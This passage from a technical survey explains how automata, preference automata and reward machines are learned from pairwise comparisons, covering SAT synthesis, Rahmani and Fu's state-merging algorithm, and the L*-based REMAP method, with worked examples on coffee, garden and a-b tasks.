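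The method is guaranteed to find the smallest automaton consistent with the data so far, which may be smaller than the correct one. The learner can correct this error by asking whether o is accepted. It could also ask the teacher to compare o with ε. If the teacher ranks o equal to or below ε, o must be rejected, but if the teacher ranks o above ε or calls the two incomparable, the comparison doesn't settle whether o is accepted. Once the learner knows that o is rejected, the solver finds no automaton with two states and tries three. Three states are still too few, since the true DFA has four, and the learner needs labels for longer words, such as those in the first example, to rule out a three-state automaton.

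More than one automaton of the smallest size may fit the data. Three two-state automata fit the answers above. One of them differs from the automaton in the table only in the transition on o from state 2, which none of the words uses. Ulyantsev and colleagues list all the smallest automata by adding a clause that forbids each solution after the solver finds it. Breadth-first numbering excludes copies that differ only in how their states are numbered, and a further rule turns unused transitions into loops, so that automata that differ only in those transitions count as one. That leaves two automata in the example. In their tests on random automata with ten states, 99 of 100 problems had more than one solution with 50 labelled words, but only 12 of 100 did with 250. A learner that can ask questions should therefore not rely on the first automaton that the solver returns. Shah and colleagues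 look for words on which the candidate automata give different results and use them to choose the next query.

### Comparisons without labels

If the teacher had given only the comparison, the search would have stopped at one state. With k = 1, the only clause for a comparison is

¬x(w,1) ∨ ¬x(v,1) ∨ ¬z(1) ∨ z(1),

which is always true. However many comparisons the learner collects, the search therefore returns a one-state automaton that accepts every word or rejects every word. Labels of only one kind don't help, since an automaton that accepts everything also fits any number of accepted words. The learner needs at least one accepted and one rejected word before it has any reason to add a state.

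This weakness comes from the membership-respecting rule, and other ways of encoding comparisons in SAT would not have it. Under the final-output rule, a strict preference between words v and w means that their outputs differ, so they must end in different states of the Moore machine. The clause ¬x(v,i) ∨ ¬x(w,i) for each state i would express this, and a single strict preference would rule out the one-state machine.

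Shehab and colleagues use constraints of this second kind to infer reward machines from an expert's policy. If the expert acts differently in the same environment state after two different words, their learner adds clauses that make those words reach different machine states. One such pair rules out a one-state machine. The learner increases the number of states until the solver finds a machine that separates every pair, and only then fits the rewards. In the patrol task with four rooms, the expert's behaviour after words of up to six symbols was enough to recover the true machine's transitions. The solver found six solutions, one for each of the 3! ways to number the three non-initial states. Their proven guarantee requires much longer words, with a length bound equal to the number of environment states times the square of the largest allowed number of machine states, or 16 × 4² = 256 for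 this task.

A comparison can also reveal differences that don't show up in a policy. In another of Shehab and colleagues' tasks, a robot must stack blocks in one arrangement and then another without passing through a forbidden arrangement. If it succeeds, it receives a reward of 1 at every later step. If it passes through the forbidden arrangement, it receives 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. In both cases its later actions don't affect the reward, so the expert acts at random. Because the expert behaves the same way after success and failure, the learner doesn't need to separate them, and it returns a machine with three states instead of the true four. A teacher who compared the two outcomes would prefer the successful one.

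## Merging states of a prefix tree built from comparisons

SAT synthesis becomes slow as automata grow. Rahmani and Fu use a faster method that merges the states of a prefix tree one pair at a time. It recovers the true automaton if the data meet certain conditions, but it may not find the smallest automaton for arbitrary data.

Their learner takes a fixed sample of triples (w, w′, b) and looks for a preference automaton (PDFA) equivalent to the teacher's. The label b is 0 if the teacher is indifferent between the two words, 1 if the teacher strictly prefers w, and ⊥ if the words are incomparable.

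### Incomparable outcomes in the garden

The PDFA for the garden task has six states and four ranks. In the table, X and Y are the two ranks that the bee robot's supervisor leaves incomparable.

| Flowers pollinated so far | Rank |
|---|---|
| Tulips, then another type | best |
| Two types, starting with daisies or orchids | X |
| Only tulips | Y |
| None | worst |
| Only daisies | worst |
| Only orchids | worst |

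The last three states share a rank but must stay separate, because pollinating an orchid raises the rank to X if the robot has pollinated only daisies but changes nothing if it has pollinated only orchids.

Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu introduced both the garden and the PDFA in *Probabilistic Planning with Partially Ordered Preferences over Temporal Goals* (2022). They give two reasons a preference order may have gaps. First, a robot may have to act before it knows all the preferences, for example because it has lost contact with a server. Second, some outcomes, like an apple and a banana, have no common standard of comparison.

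These gaps affect what the robot should do. Rain and a roaming bird can interrupt its work, so each policy determines only the probability of each outcome. Suppose two policies have the following probabilities.

| Policy | Best | X | Y | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

If X and Y were tied, A would be better, because it avoids the worst outcome more often and reaches the best outcome equally often. If X and Y are incomparable, neither policy is better, because A is more likely to reach "best or X" (0.7 against 0.3) and B is more likely to reach "best or Y" (0.6 against 0.3). A learner that recorded the missing ranking as a tie would therefore make the planner discard B, although the supervisor never said that A was preferable.

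In *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments*, Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu (2024) computed policies for a robot whose battery lasts 12 steps. They treated "best", "best or X" and "best or Y" as separate objectives and varied the weights on them. One policy reached the best outcome with probability 0.110, X with 0.689 and Y with 0.181. Others reached the best outcome with probability about 0.24, and none of those was better than another on both remaining objectives.

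The 2022 planner needs someone to supply the PDFA. The 2024 version builds the PDFA from temporal logic formulas, which use operators such as "until" and "eventually", but the user still has to write a formula for each goal and rank the goals. Learning from comparisons removes that work, since the supervisor only has to judge pairs of words such as td and do.

### Why the smallest PDFA is hard to find

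Rahmani and Fu prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether some PDFA with at most k states agrees with a given sample. Checking a proposed PDFA is easy, because one only has to run both words of every triple through it and compare the ranks of the states they reach.

The hardness proof reduces DFA identification to a problem about comparisons. It treats all accepted words as equally preferred, does the same for all rejected words, and ranks every accepted word above every rejected one. With p accepted and n rejected words, this gives p² + n² + pn triples. The seven labelled words used earlier for the coffee task, one accepted and six rejected, give 1 + 36 + 6 = 43 triples.

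If a DFA fits the labels, giving its accepting states a high rank and its rejecting states a low one produces a PDFA with the same states that fits the triples. Any PDFA that fits the triples must give all the accepted words one rank and all the rejected words a lower one, so making the states with the higher rank accepting and all others rejecting gives a DFA that fits the labels. The smallest PDFA therefore has as many states as the smallest DFA, which is four in the coffee example, and finding it is at least as hard as DFA identification.

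Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara (2026) show in *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string* that DFA identification remains NP-hard even when the labelled words are all the prefixes of one binary string. This is like watching a single episode and learning the correct output after every step. Rahmani and Fu's reduction implies that identifying a PDFA is also NP-hard when a teacher compares only the prefixes of one trajectory.

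### Ranks from groups of indifferent words

Rahmani and Fu adapt RPNI (regular positive and negative inference), an algorithm that José Oncina and Pedro García published in 1992 for learning a DFA from accepted and rejected words. In the version described in *Scalable Learning of One-Counter Automata via State-Merging Algorithms* (2025), RPNI builds a prefix tree from the accepted words and goes through pairs of its nodes in a fixed order, merging a pair if the resulting DFA still agrees with all the labels. *An Automaton Learning Approach to Solving Safety Games over Infinite Graphs* (2016) describes merging as generalisation, because each merge can enlarge the set of words that the DFA accepts. The final automaton is often small.

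Comparisons supply no labels, so Rahmani and Fu's learner must first infer ranks. It builds a graph whose nodes are the words in the sample and joins two words if the teacher is indifferent between them. Each connected component becomes a group with its own rank, so two words can share a rank without being compared directly if a chain of indifferent pairs connects them.

The learner then puts one group above another if the teacher strictly prefers some word in the first to some word in the second, and it adds every ordering that follows by transitivity. In Rahmani and Fu's running example over the symbols a and b, the "blue" group is {aa, bb, aabb} and the "orange" group is {a, aba, abb, baa, bbb}. The sample contains a strict preference for bb over abb, which is enough to put all three blue words above all five orange words, ordering 15 pairs. A third group, "green", includes ba, abaa and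 abbb. The teacher prefers ba to a, among other pairs, so green also ranks above orange, but the sample does not determine the order between green and blue.

An answer of "incomparable" adds two words to the tree but does not join or order any groups. In the learned PDFA, two groups are incomparable whenever the other answers imply no order between them. The PDFA therefore does not distinguish pairs that the teacher declared incomparable from pairs that nobody asked about.

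Next, the learner builds a prefix tree from all the words in the sample. A node whose word occurs in a comparison gets the rank of its group, while a node whose word is only a prefix of a longer word has no rank yet. The tree in the example has 15 nodes, and those without a rank include ε, b and aab.

### Accepted and rejected merges

The algorithm visits the nodes in order of word length, and alphabetically within each length (ε, a, b, aa, ab, ba, bb and so on). It tries to merge each node with the states that come earlier in this order and keeps the first merge that works. Two states can merge if they have the same rank or at least one of them has no rank.

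As in the SAT encoding, merging two states also requires merging their successors on each symbol, and possibly the successors of those. If this would merge two states with different ranks, the algorithm undoes the whole attempt.

The algorithm first tries to merge a with ε. Their ranks don't conflict, since a is orange and ε has no rank. The merged state is orange and has two transitions on the symbol a, one to itself (originally from ε to a) and one to aa (originally from a to aa). Determinism would require merging aa into it as well, but aa is blue, so the algorithm rejects the merge.

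The node b also remains a separate state. Merging it with ε would force a (orange) and ba (green) together, and merging it with a would force aa (blue) and ba (green) together.

The node aa can merge with ε. On the symbol b, the merged state leads to b and aab, neither of which has a rank, so these merge. Their successors on b are bb and aabb, which are both blue, so they merge too. No conflict arises, so the algorithm keeps all three merges. The automaton now returns to its initial state after reading aa, so it gives a rank to words such as aaaa that do not occur in the sample.

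Two steps later, ba cannot merge with ε, a or b, but it can merge with ab. That merge forces baa to merge with aba, and both are orange. Once the algorithm has gone through all the nodes, four states remain.

| State | Nodes merged into it | Rank | on a | on b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | ε, aa, bb, aabb | blue | a | b |
| a | a, abb | orange | ε | ab |
| b | b, aab, aba, baa, bbb | orange | ab | ε |
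| ab | ab, ba, abaa, abbb | green | b | a |

This automaton tracks whether the numbers of a's and b's read so far are each odd or even. Words of even length rank above words of odd length, but a word with two even counts is incomparable to a word with two odd counts. If the teacher had been indifferent between those two kinds of word, blue and green would be one rank and two states would be enough, one for even lengths and one for odd. Treating incomparability as a tie would mislead the planner in the garden example, and here it would also change the number of states.

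The running time grows at most in proportion to m³|Σ|² + |S|³, where m is the total length of the words in the sample, |Σ| the number of symbols and |S| the number of triples. On the example, the program took 0.074 seconds on average.

Other merging algorithms choose the order differently. According to *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025), the leading method for learning DFAs from fixed data is evidence-driven state merging, which scores the possible merges and carries out the highest-scoring one. *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (von Berg and Aichernig, 2025) presents a general merging program in which a new variant mainly needs a rule for which states are compatible and a way to score merges. Rahmani and Fu's rule about ranks is such a compatibility rule, so it could be combined with scoring, but their proof of correctness relies on the fixed order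 and would need to be redone.

### When merging finds the true automaton

The algorithm never reconsiders a merge it has kept, so missing data can cause an early error that persists. Suppose the example sample contained no words beginning with ba and no comparison involving ab. Nothing would then prevent the algorithm from merging b with a. The automaton would send ab and bb to the same state and rank them as equal, although they are incomparable.

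Rahmani and Fu call a sample "characteristic" if it rules out such mistakes. Their definition uses the shortest word that leads to each state of the smallest true PDFA, taking the alphabetically first if there are several. In the example these words are ε, a, b and ab. Extending each by one symbol, and adding ε, gives a set of words that exercises every transition: ε, a, b, aa, ab, ba, bb, aba and abb. A characteristic sample meets four conditions:

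- Every word in this larger set is a prefix of some word in the sample.
- If one of the shortest words and a word from the larger set lead to different states, the sample contains both words with some common ending added, and the answers show that the two extended words differ in rank.
- Every state is the end point of at least one word in the sample.
- For any two words in the sample that are equal or strictly ordered, this relation follows from the answers, even if the teacher never compared them directly.

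Appending a common ending separates states of equal rank, as it did for c and o in the coffee task. Here a and b are both orange, but appending a to each gives aa and ba, which the teacher calls incomparable.

If the sample is characteristic, the algorithm returns the smallest PDFA equivalent to the true one. This is consistent with the hardness result, which concerns arbitrary samples.

Ordinary data can easily fail these conditions. Recorded trajectories mostly show common behaviour and may never exercise some transitions, and two trajectories rarely share the exact ending needed to tell two states apart. The last condition requires a chain of indifferent pairs between any two words of equal rank, which scattered comparisons may not provide. Users can't check in advance whether a sample meets the conditions, because the conditions refer to the unknown automaton. The guarantee also assumes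 correct answers, since a single mistaken "indifferent" can join two groups that should be separate.

### Results on random samples from the garden

Rahmani and Fu tested how often the algorithm learns the correct PDFA from random data, using the six-state garden PDFA as the true automaton. At each step in building a word, they added a tulip, a daisy or an orchid, or stopped, each with probability 0.25, which gives an average length of three symbols. For each sample size from 50 to 700 words, they generated ten samples. They compared each word with a third of the others in one experiment and with half in another. The table shows how many of the ten samples were characteristic and from how many the algorithm learned the correct PDFA.

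| Words | Characteristic, one third | Correct, one third | Characteristic, half | Correct, half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 200 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| 300 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 400 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 500 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| 600 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 700 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

Comparing each word with more of the others helped more than adding words. With 200 words, comparing each with half of the others gave the correct PDFA nine times out of ten. With 500 words, comparing each with a third of the others gave the correct PDFA only four times out of ten. The average running time rose from about 0.05 seconds for 50 words to 29 and 40 seconds for 700 words.

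Rahmani and Fu also recorded which conditions each sample violated. When they used at least 300 words and compared each word with a third of the others, every failure came from violating the last condition, which requires the answers to determine how the words in the sample relate. In 11 of the 12 settings with at least 200 words, the number of correct automata equaled the number of samples that met this condition.

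A likely explanation is that some ranks contain very few words. Only one word of each length (t, tt, ttt and so on) consists entirely of tulips. If a sample contains three such words and the teacher compares each pair with probability 1/3, the chance that indifferent pairs connect all three is only 7/27 (about 26%), and it rises to 50% if the probability is 1/2. If the words are not all connected, the learner puts them in separate groups, treats the groups as different ranks, and cannot merge states that belong together.

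The condition about common endings seems to matter less. It requires the answers to show that the two extended words differ, but the algorithm only needs the words to be in different groups. They are in different groups whenever no chain of indifferent pairs connects them. This may be why six of the 200-word samples in the first experiment gave the correct PDFA although only three were characteristic.

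The experiments support the proof, since every characteristic sample led to the correct automaton, but they give little evidence about learning from people. The program took all its comparisons from the true PDFA, so no answer was wrong. Even with 200 words, comparing each with half of the others takes about 10,000 comparisons, far more than a supervisor could reasonably judge for a six-state task. Most of those answers are redundant, because a few well-chosen comparisons can connect a group and order it relative to the others.

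A learner that chose its own comparisons could avoid much of this redundancy, but Rahmani and Fu leave active learning to future work. Their algorithm also must start again whenever a new comparison arrives, and they suggest an incremental version that would update the existing automaton instead.

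## Learning by asking: L* with comparisons in place of labels

L* is the standard algorithm for a learner that chooses its own queries. In *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*, Angluin (1987) proved that a learner can recover any DFA exactly if a teacher answers membership and equivalence queries. Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri built REMAP on L* and replaced the membership queries with comparisons. They released a revised version of their paper under a new title in May 2025.

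An efficient learner needs both of Angluin's queries. Membership queries alone can never confirm that an automaton is right, because infinitely many DFAs agree with any finite set of labels. Even if the learner knows a limit on the number of states, it may have to try about a million words to find the only one the automaton accepts, if that word is a binary string of length 20. Comparing words two at a time would at best halve that number, because any two rejected words tie. With equivalence queries alone, the learner could eventually find the right DFA by proposing every DFA in turn, but no algorithm that uses only equivalence queries can learn DFAs in polynomial time.

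### Angluin's observation table

The learner knows the alphabet in advance, as in the lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*. L* records the teacher's answers in a table. Each row is labeled by a word called a prefix, and each column by a word called a suffix. The cell in row s and column e holds the output of the combined word se.

The table has a row for each prefix in a set S, which always includes the empty word ε, and for every one-symbol extension of those prefixes. The set of suffixes, E, also starts with ε alone. Two prefixes that lead to the same state must have equal outputs for every suffix. Different rows therefore prove that their prefixes lead to different states, but equal rows only suggest that they lead to the same state, since a suffix outside E might still separate them.

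The learner can read an automaton off the table once it meets two conditions.

- The table is closed if the row of every extended word equals the row of some word in S. Otherwise some transition would lead to a state that the learner has not yet listed. The remedy is to add the extended word to S.
- The table is consistent if, whenever two words in S have equal rows, their rows are still equal after adding the same symbol to both. Otherwise one state would have two next states for that symbol. The remedy is to find the symbol x and suffix e that expose the difference and add xe to E, which gives the two words different rows.

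The pseudocode in *Learning Automata* (2024), adapted from Angluin's paper, repeats these repairs until the table is closed and consistent. Each distinct row of S then becomes a state. The row of ε is the initial state, the column ε gives each state's output, and reading symbol x moves the automaton from the state of row s to the state of row sx. The learner submits this automaton in an equivalence query. If the teacher returns a counterexample, the learner adds it and all its prefixes to S, fills in the new cells and resumes the repairs.

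On the coffee task, L* first queries ε, c and o. All three have output 0, so the first hypothesis has one state and always outputs 0. Suppose the teacher returns co as a counterexample. The learner adds c and co to S. The rows for ε and c are equal, but o has output 0 and co has output 1, so the table is not consistent and the learner adds the suffix o.

This gives three states, one too few. After coc, a visit to the office gives no reward, just as at the start, so coc and ε have the same row. The hypothesis therefore returns to the initial state after a delivery and gives a reward for a second coffee. The teacher can return cocco, for which the hypothesis outputs 1 instead of 0. Once the learner has added this word and its prefixes, it finds another inconsistency. The words ε and coc have equal rows, but adding c to both gives c and cocc, which differ in the column o. The learner adds the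 suffix co, and the table then has four distinct rows.

| Prefix | ε | o | co | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0 | 0 | 1 | start |
| c | 0 | 1 | 1 | has coffee |
| co | 1 | 0 | 0 | just delivered |
| coc | 0 | 0 | 0 | finished |

These are the four states of the coffee task's Moore machine. The column for the suffix o shows whether going to the office now would earn a reward, and the column for co shows whether fetching coffee first and then going would.

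### Variables in place of labels

A teacher who only compares words cannot fill in this table. At the start of the coffee task, the teacher would say that ε, c and o are equal, but their outputs could all be 0 or all be 1. The learner can still check whether the table is closed and consistent without knowing any values, because both conditions depend only on which cells are equal, and comparisons show this under the final-output rule. REMAP therefore puts variables in the cells and assigns numbers to them later. Hsiung and colleagues call this table a symbolic observation table.

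1. It gives every new word in the table a variable for its unknown output. A word that occurs in several cells has the same variable in all of them. The word b, for instance, belongs both in row b under ε and in row ε under b.
2. It sorts the new words by asking the teacher to compare them. The program uses randomised quicksort, which picks a word at random, compares the other new words with it, and divides them into worse, equal and better. It then sorts the worse and better words in the same way and merges the result into the list of words it sorted earlier.
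3. It merges the variables of words that the teacher ranked as equal. One variable represents each group and replaces the others in the table and in the recorded inequalities. This step, unification, is final: REMAP never has to undo a merge, as QUINTIC sometimes does.
4. It repairs the table as L* does, repeating steps 1 to 3 for any new words, until the table is closed and consistent.
5. It reads off the states and transitions. The outputs are still variables, so this "symbolic hypothesis" stands for a whole set of Moore machines that differ only in their outputs.
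6. It passes the inequalities, any values it already knows and the list of possible outputs to an SMT solver, which finds a value for each variable.
7. It submits the resulting Moore machine in an equivalence query. If the machine is wrong, the teacher returns a counterexample together with its true output. REMAP adds the word and its prefixes to S, goes back to step 1, and records the output as the value of the word's variable.

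Sorting saves comparisons because the learner can infer many answers. If the teacher ranks u above v and v above w, the learner doesn't have to ask about u and w.

### A target with three states

Hsiung and colleagues illustrate REMAP with a target that outputs 1 for any number of a's followed by one b, and 0 for every other word. The words b, ab and aab have output 1, while ε, a, ba and bb have output 0. The learner is given the two possible outputs, 0 and 1, in advance.

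The first table has the single column ε and the rows ε, a and b. The teacher ranks ε and a equal and prefers b to both, so unification leaves two variables, x for ε and a, and y for b, with y > x. The table is not closed, because no word in S has y in its row. The learner adds b to S, which requires new rows for ba and bb. The teacher ranks both words equal to ε.

| Word | In S? | ε |
|---|---|---|
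| ε | yes | x |
| b | yes | y |
| a | no | x |
| ba | no | x |
| bb | no | x |

The table is now closed and consistent and gives two states. The solver must assign 0 or 1 to each of x and y, with y > x, so it sets x = 0 and y = 1.

| State | Output | on a | on b |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0 | ε | b |
| b | 1 | ε | ε |

This machine returns to its initial state after reading b and then any one symbol, so it outputs 1 for bab. The teacher returns bab as a counterexample, along with its true output, 0.

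The learner adds ba and bab to S, and their extensions baa, baba and babb to the lower part of the table. The teacher ranks all the new words as equal to ε, so each has x in the column ε. Now ε and ba have equal rows, but appending b to each gives b, with output y, and bab, with output x. The table is not consistent, so the learner adds the suffix b.

| Word | In S? | ε | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | yes | x | y |
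| b | yes | y | x |
| ba | yes | x | x |
| bab | yes | x | x |
| a | no | x | y |
| bb | no | x | x |
| baa | no | x | x |
| baba | no | x | x |
| babb | no | x | x |

The column b separates ε from ba, because one more b gives a 1 from the initial state but not after an error. The four words in S have three distinct rows, and the table is closed and consistent again. The solver still sets x = 0 and y = 1, and the teacher accepts the new machine.

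| State | Output | on a | on b |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0 | ε | b |
| b | 1 | ba | ba |
| ba | 0 | ba | ba |

Hsiung and colleagues also ran L* on this target. It built the same tables, with 0 for x and 1 for y, and received the same counterexample.

As a reward machine, this target describes a task that ends when b first occurs. The state ba is then the absorbing HALT state that Hsiung and colleagues add to their tasks, and the reward machine they derive has only two states. Even so, much of REMAP's work concerns the HALT state, since 10 of the 14 different words in its final table continue after the first b.

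### Why REMAP stops at the smallest machine

We can measure REMAP's progress by the number of states in its hypothesis and the number of output values the learner knows for certain. Neither number ever decreases, and Hsiung and colleagues prove that every counterexample increases at least one of them.

If the counterexample is already in the table, the learner has ranked it correctly, so the solver must have guessed its value wrong. Suppose the possible outputs in the example above were 0, 1 and 5. After the first two-state table, the learner would know only that y > x, and the solver might set x = 0 and y = 5. The teacher could then return b with its true value, 1. The hypothesis would keep its two states, but the learner would now know that y = 1 and therefore that x = 0.

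If the counterexample is new, the learner first finds its place in the ranking. If its output differs from that of every earlier word, the learner gains a known value and a new state. If it ties with words whose value the solver guessed wrongly, the teacher's answer corrects that value.

In the remaining case, the value was right but the transitions were wrong, as with bab, and the hypothesis must gain a state. Given the values the solver chose, the old machine was the only one of its size (apart from renaming the states) that fitted the old table, and it gave the wrong output for bab. The new machine fits the old table and also gives the right output for bab, so it must be larger.

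The hypothesis can never have more states than the smallest correct machine, because two words in S have different rows only if some suffix gives them different outputs, and such words must lead to different states in the true machine. The number of known values also cannot exceed the number of different outputs. If the smallest correct machine has n states and the list contains k outputs, REMAP therefore needs at most n + k − 1 equivalence queries, and it may need fewer if the solver guesses well. Hsiung and colleagues also tested REMAP on Moore machines with 3 to 14 states that sort words into classes, and observed that a run can end before the teacher has supplied every value, but never before the hypothesis has the right number of states.

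The argument about rows also shows that when the teacher accepts REMAP's hypothesis, no smaller Moore machine can be correct. Any machine that agrees with the teacher's answers must have a separate state for each distinct row, and REMAP's hypothesis has exactly one state for each.

In SAT-based synthesis, a clique of words that could not share a state gave a lower bound on the size of the automaton. The distinct rows in REMAP's table form such a clique, since every two of them differ on some suffix. A fixed set of data may not contain a clique as large as the smallest automaton, in which case the solver must rule out smaller sizes by search. REMAP instead asks about the words it needs to complete the clique. The NP-hardness results for passive learning don't apply here, because they concern fixed data.

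### Ties and a single ranking

REMAP's guarantees assume a teacher who can place all words in one consistent ranking with ties. The ties are necessary because two rows can match only if the teacher has called words equal. If the teacher had to name a winner every time and broke ties arbitrarily, every word would have its own variable. In the example, a would have a different variable from ε, so the learner would add a to S to close the table. It would then have to add aa or some other extension for the same reason, and so on. The table would never close, and REMAP would never produce a hypothesis.

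If the teacher reports ties reliably, comparisons give the learner almost as much information as labels would. Once the learner in the example knows that b is better than ε, it can compare any new word with b. A tie means the word's output is 1, and a preference for b means it is 0, so each comparison answers a membership query. With more outputs, the learner can keep one reference word for each level and find a new word's level by binary search, which would take at most three comparisons for seven levels.

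REMAP's teacher must pick the better of two words and also recognise when they are exactly equal, which amounts to knowing that they belong to the same class. This makes REMAP less different from L* in practice, since someone who can do that for "safe", "risky" and "dangerous" could probably name the class as well. Comparisons are more useful when the classes have no obvious names or numbers but a person can still tell whether two outcomes are equally good.

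The ranking must also cover every pair of words. REMAP doesn't accept "incomparable" as an answer, so it cannot represent the supervisor's preferences in the garden task. If the supervisor called the two incomparable outcomes equal, REMAP would merge their variables and might then merge states that should be separate. It would be safer to consistently rank one outcome above the other. The learned machine would then contain a preference that the supervisor doesn't have, but it would keep all the states.

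The learner can miss contradictions in the teacher's preferences. If the teacher prefers u to v, v to w and w to u, no values satisfy all three preferences, and the solver would report this if it had all three. But while sorting, the learner may ask about only two of the pairs and infer the third. It would then record the opposite of the teacher's preference for that pair, and the table would not show the contradiction.

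### The value that comes with a counterexample

REMAP's teacher gives the true output with each counterexample, which is a value label rather than a comparison. A person who found it hard to score trajectories would still have to score the counterexamples, although there are usually far fewer of them than comparisons.

In the a-and-b example, the learner did not need the value. It already knew that y > x and that the outputs were 0 and 1, so x had to be 0 and y had to be 1. In general, once the comparisons have revealed as many levels as there are possible outputs, the order fixes all the values. The labels matter when the list of possible outputs includes some that the learner has not yet seen, or when every word so far has tied. In the coffee task, REMAP's first hypothesis has a single state, and the solver can set its output to 1, which the teacher would then have to correct.

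Hsiung and colleagues distinguish this "strong" feedback from "weak" feedback, which tells the learner only that the hypothesis gave the counterexample the wrong value. Any counterexample implies this, so a teacher giving weak feedback returns only a word. With two possible outputs, weak feedback is as informative as strong feedback, because ruling out one value leaves the other.

With more outputs, weak feedback can require many more equivalence queries than strong feedback. Suppose the possible outputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 10 and the true machine uses only 8, 9 and 10. The learner finds three levels from comparisons, and a solver that always picks the smallest values allowed starts with 1, 2 and 3. Suppose also that the teacher always returns a word from the highest level that is still wrong. With strong feedback, the learner needs three counterexamples, one to correct each level.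 With weak feedback, each counterexample rules out only one value for one level. The learner has to rule out 3 to 9 for the top level, then 2 to 8 for the middle level and 1 to 7 for the bottom level. This takes 21 counterexamples, each requiring another equivalence query.

Weak feedback requires a finite list of possible outputs, because without one the solver could propose wrong values forever. Strong feedback would work without the list, since a finite machine has finitely many outputs and each value the teacher supplies determines one of them. REMAP still requires the list in both cases and restricts the solver to its values. That is reasonable for a programmed task with rewards of 0 and 1, but a person who can only say which trajectory is better may have no such list, and someone else would then have to choose the numbers.

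The learner could avoid values altogether if the teacher answered equivalence queries with two words that the hypothesis ranks in the wrong order, instead of one word with the wrong output. The learner would add both words and their prefixes to S. The termination argument still works, because a machine with the same number of states would repeat the mistake, so every such pair adds a state. The learner would recover the correct states and transitions from comparisons alone, but it would know only the order of the outputs. This would be enough for classes such as "safe" and "risky", but not for the earlier task with mail and coffee, where the agent's best choice depends on the exact rewards.

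## When trajectories are compared by total reward

REMAP treats each answer as information about the last reward of each word, but under the return rule, an answer compares two sums of rewards. Which rewards are in each sum depends on the machine's unknown transitions, so the learner has to infer the transitions and the rewards together.

### Writing a comparison as an inequality

Suppose the machine has k states. The unknowns are the next state δ(u, σ) and the reward r(u, σ) for every state u and symbol σ. A word w = σ₁σ₂…σₙ produces a run u₀, u₁, …, uₙ, where u₀ is the initial state and each uₜ = δ(uₜ₋₁, σₜ). Its return is

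G(w) = r(u₀, σ₁) + γr(u₁, σ₂) + … + γⁿ⁻¹r(uₙ₋₁, σₙ).

If the teacher prefers x to y, the learner adds the constraint

G(x) ≥ G(y) + 1.

If the teacher calls the words equal, it adds G(x) = G(y).

Linear programming solvers do not accept the strict inequality G(x) > G(y), so the constraint uses a margin of 1 instead. This margin excludes no transition structure, because rewards can be rescaled. If a machine ranks every pair correctly and its smallest gap between two unequal returns is 0.02, multiplying all its rewards by 50 raises that gap to 1 and leaves the transitions, the ties and the order of all words unchanged. This argument fails if the learner knows some reward values or must choose them from a fixed list, since it then can't rescale them. It should then use the strict inequality, which SMT solvers can handle.

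### Solving for the run and the rewards

If the learner knew each word's run, every return would be a known combination of rewards, and linear programming could find suitable values. To handle unknown runs, it can reuse the prefix tree from SAT-based synthesis. As before, the variable x(v,i) means that node v has state i. Each node also gets a number g(v), the return of the word that ends there, with g(ε) = 0. If node v is the child of node p along symbol a, then for every state i

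x(p,i) ⟹ g(v) = g(p) + γ^|p| r(i,a),

where |p| is the length of the word at p. Each comparison then adds a single inequality between two of these numbers.

The logical part of an SMT solver assigns a candidate state to each node, and the arithmetic part checks whether any rewards satisfy the resulting equations and inequalities. If none do, the arithmetic part identifies a set of conflicting constraints, and the solver adds a clause that excludes this combination. The constraints are linear only if the learner is given γ in advance.

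A mixed-integer solver can do the same with 0–1 variables. For a large constant M, the implication becomes

−M(1 − x(p,i)) ≤ g(v) − g(p) − γ^|p| r(i,a) ≤ M(1 − x(p,i)).

When x(p,i) = 1, both bounds are zero, so the equation must hold. When x(p,i) = 0, the bounds are too wide to restrict the middle expression. M must be larger than any value that expression can take, so the learner must limit the size of the rewards. If the limit is too tight for the chosen margin, the solver may wrongly reject a small machine and return a larger one.

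As in SAT synthesis, the learner raises k from 1, so the first machine it finds is a smallest one. The search ends if the answers don't contradict one another, because a machine with a separate state for each node of the tree can give each word any return through the reward for that word's last step.

No published work appears to have tested this encoding on a fixed set of return comparisons, but results for a related problem suggest that solver time could be a serious limit. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) tested an integer programming method by Hyde and Santos that infers reward machines from recorded traces. That method timed out on a 5-by-5 environment where the paper's own method found the correct automaton in 56.1 seconds.

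### A preference for co over oc

A single comparison can show that a task needs memory. Suppose the teacher in the coffee task prefers co to oc. A one-state machine has only two rewards, r(c) and r(o), and without discounting the constraint is

r(c) + r(o) ≥ r(o) + r(c) + 1,

which simplifies to 0 ≥ 1. No one-state machine fits, because such a machine can only add up how often each symbol occurs, and both words contain one c and one o.

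With two states, the solver can find the following machine, which gives co a return of 1 and oc a return of 0.

| State | on c | on o |
|---|---|---|
| no coffee | has coffee, reward 0 | no coffee, reward 0 |
| has coffee | has coffee, reward 0 | no coffee, reward 1 |

Discounting changes the conclusion, because the return of co in a one-state machine becomes r(c) + γr(o) and that of oc becomes r(o) + γr(c). The difference is (1 − γ)(r(c) − r(o)), which is positive whenever r(c) is larger than r(o). With γ = 0.9, rewards of 10 for c and 0 for o give returns of 10 and 9, which satisfies the margin. This reward machine ranks co higher only because the coffee arrives earlier, and an agent trained on it would keep visiting the coffee machine and have no reason to deliver anything. If the teacher also calls c and o equal, that answer rules out this reward machine, because then r(c) = r(o) and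 every one-state machine gives co and oc the same return, whatever the discount.

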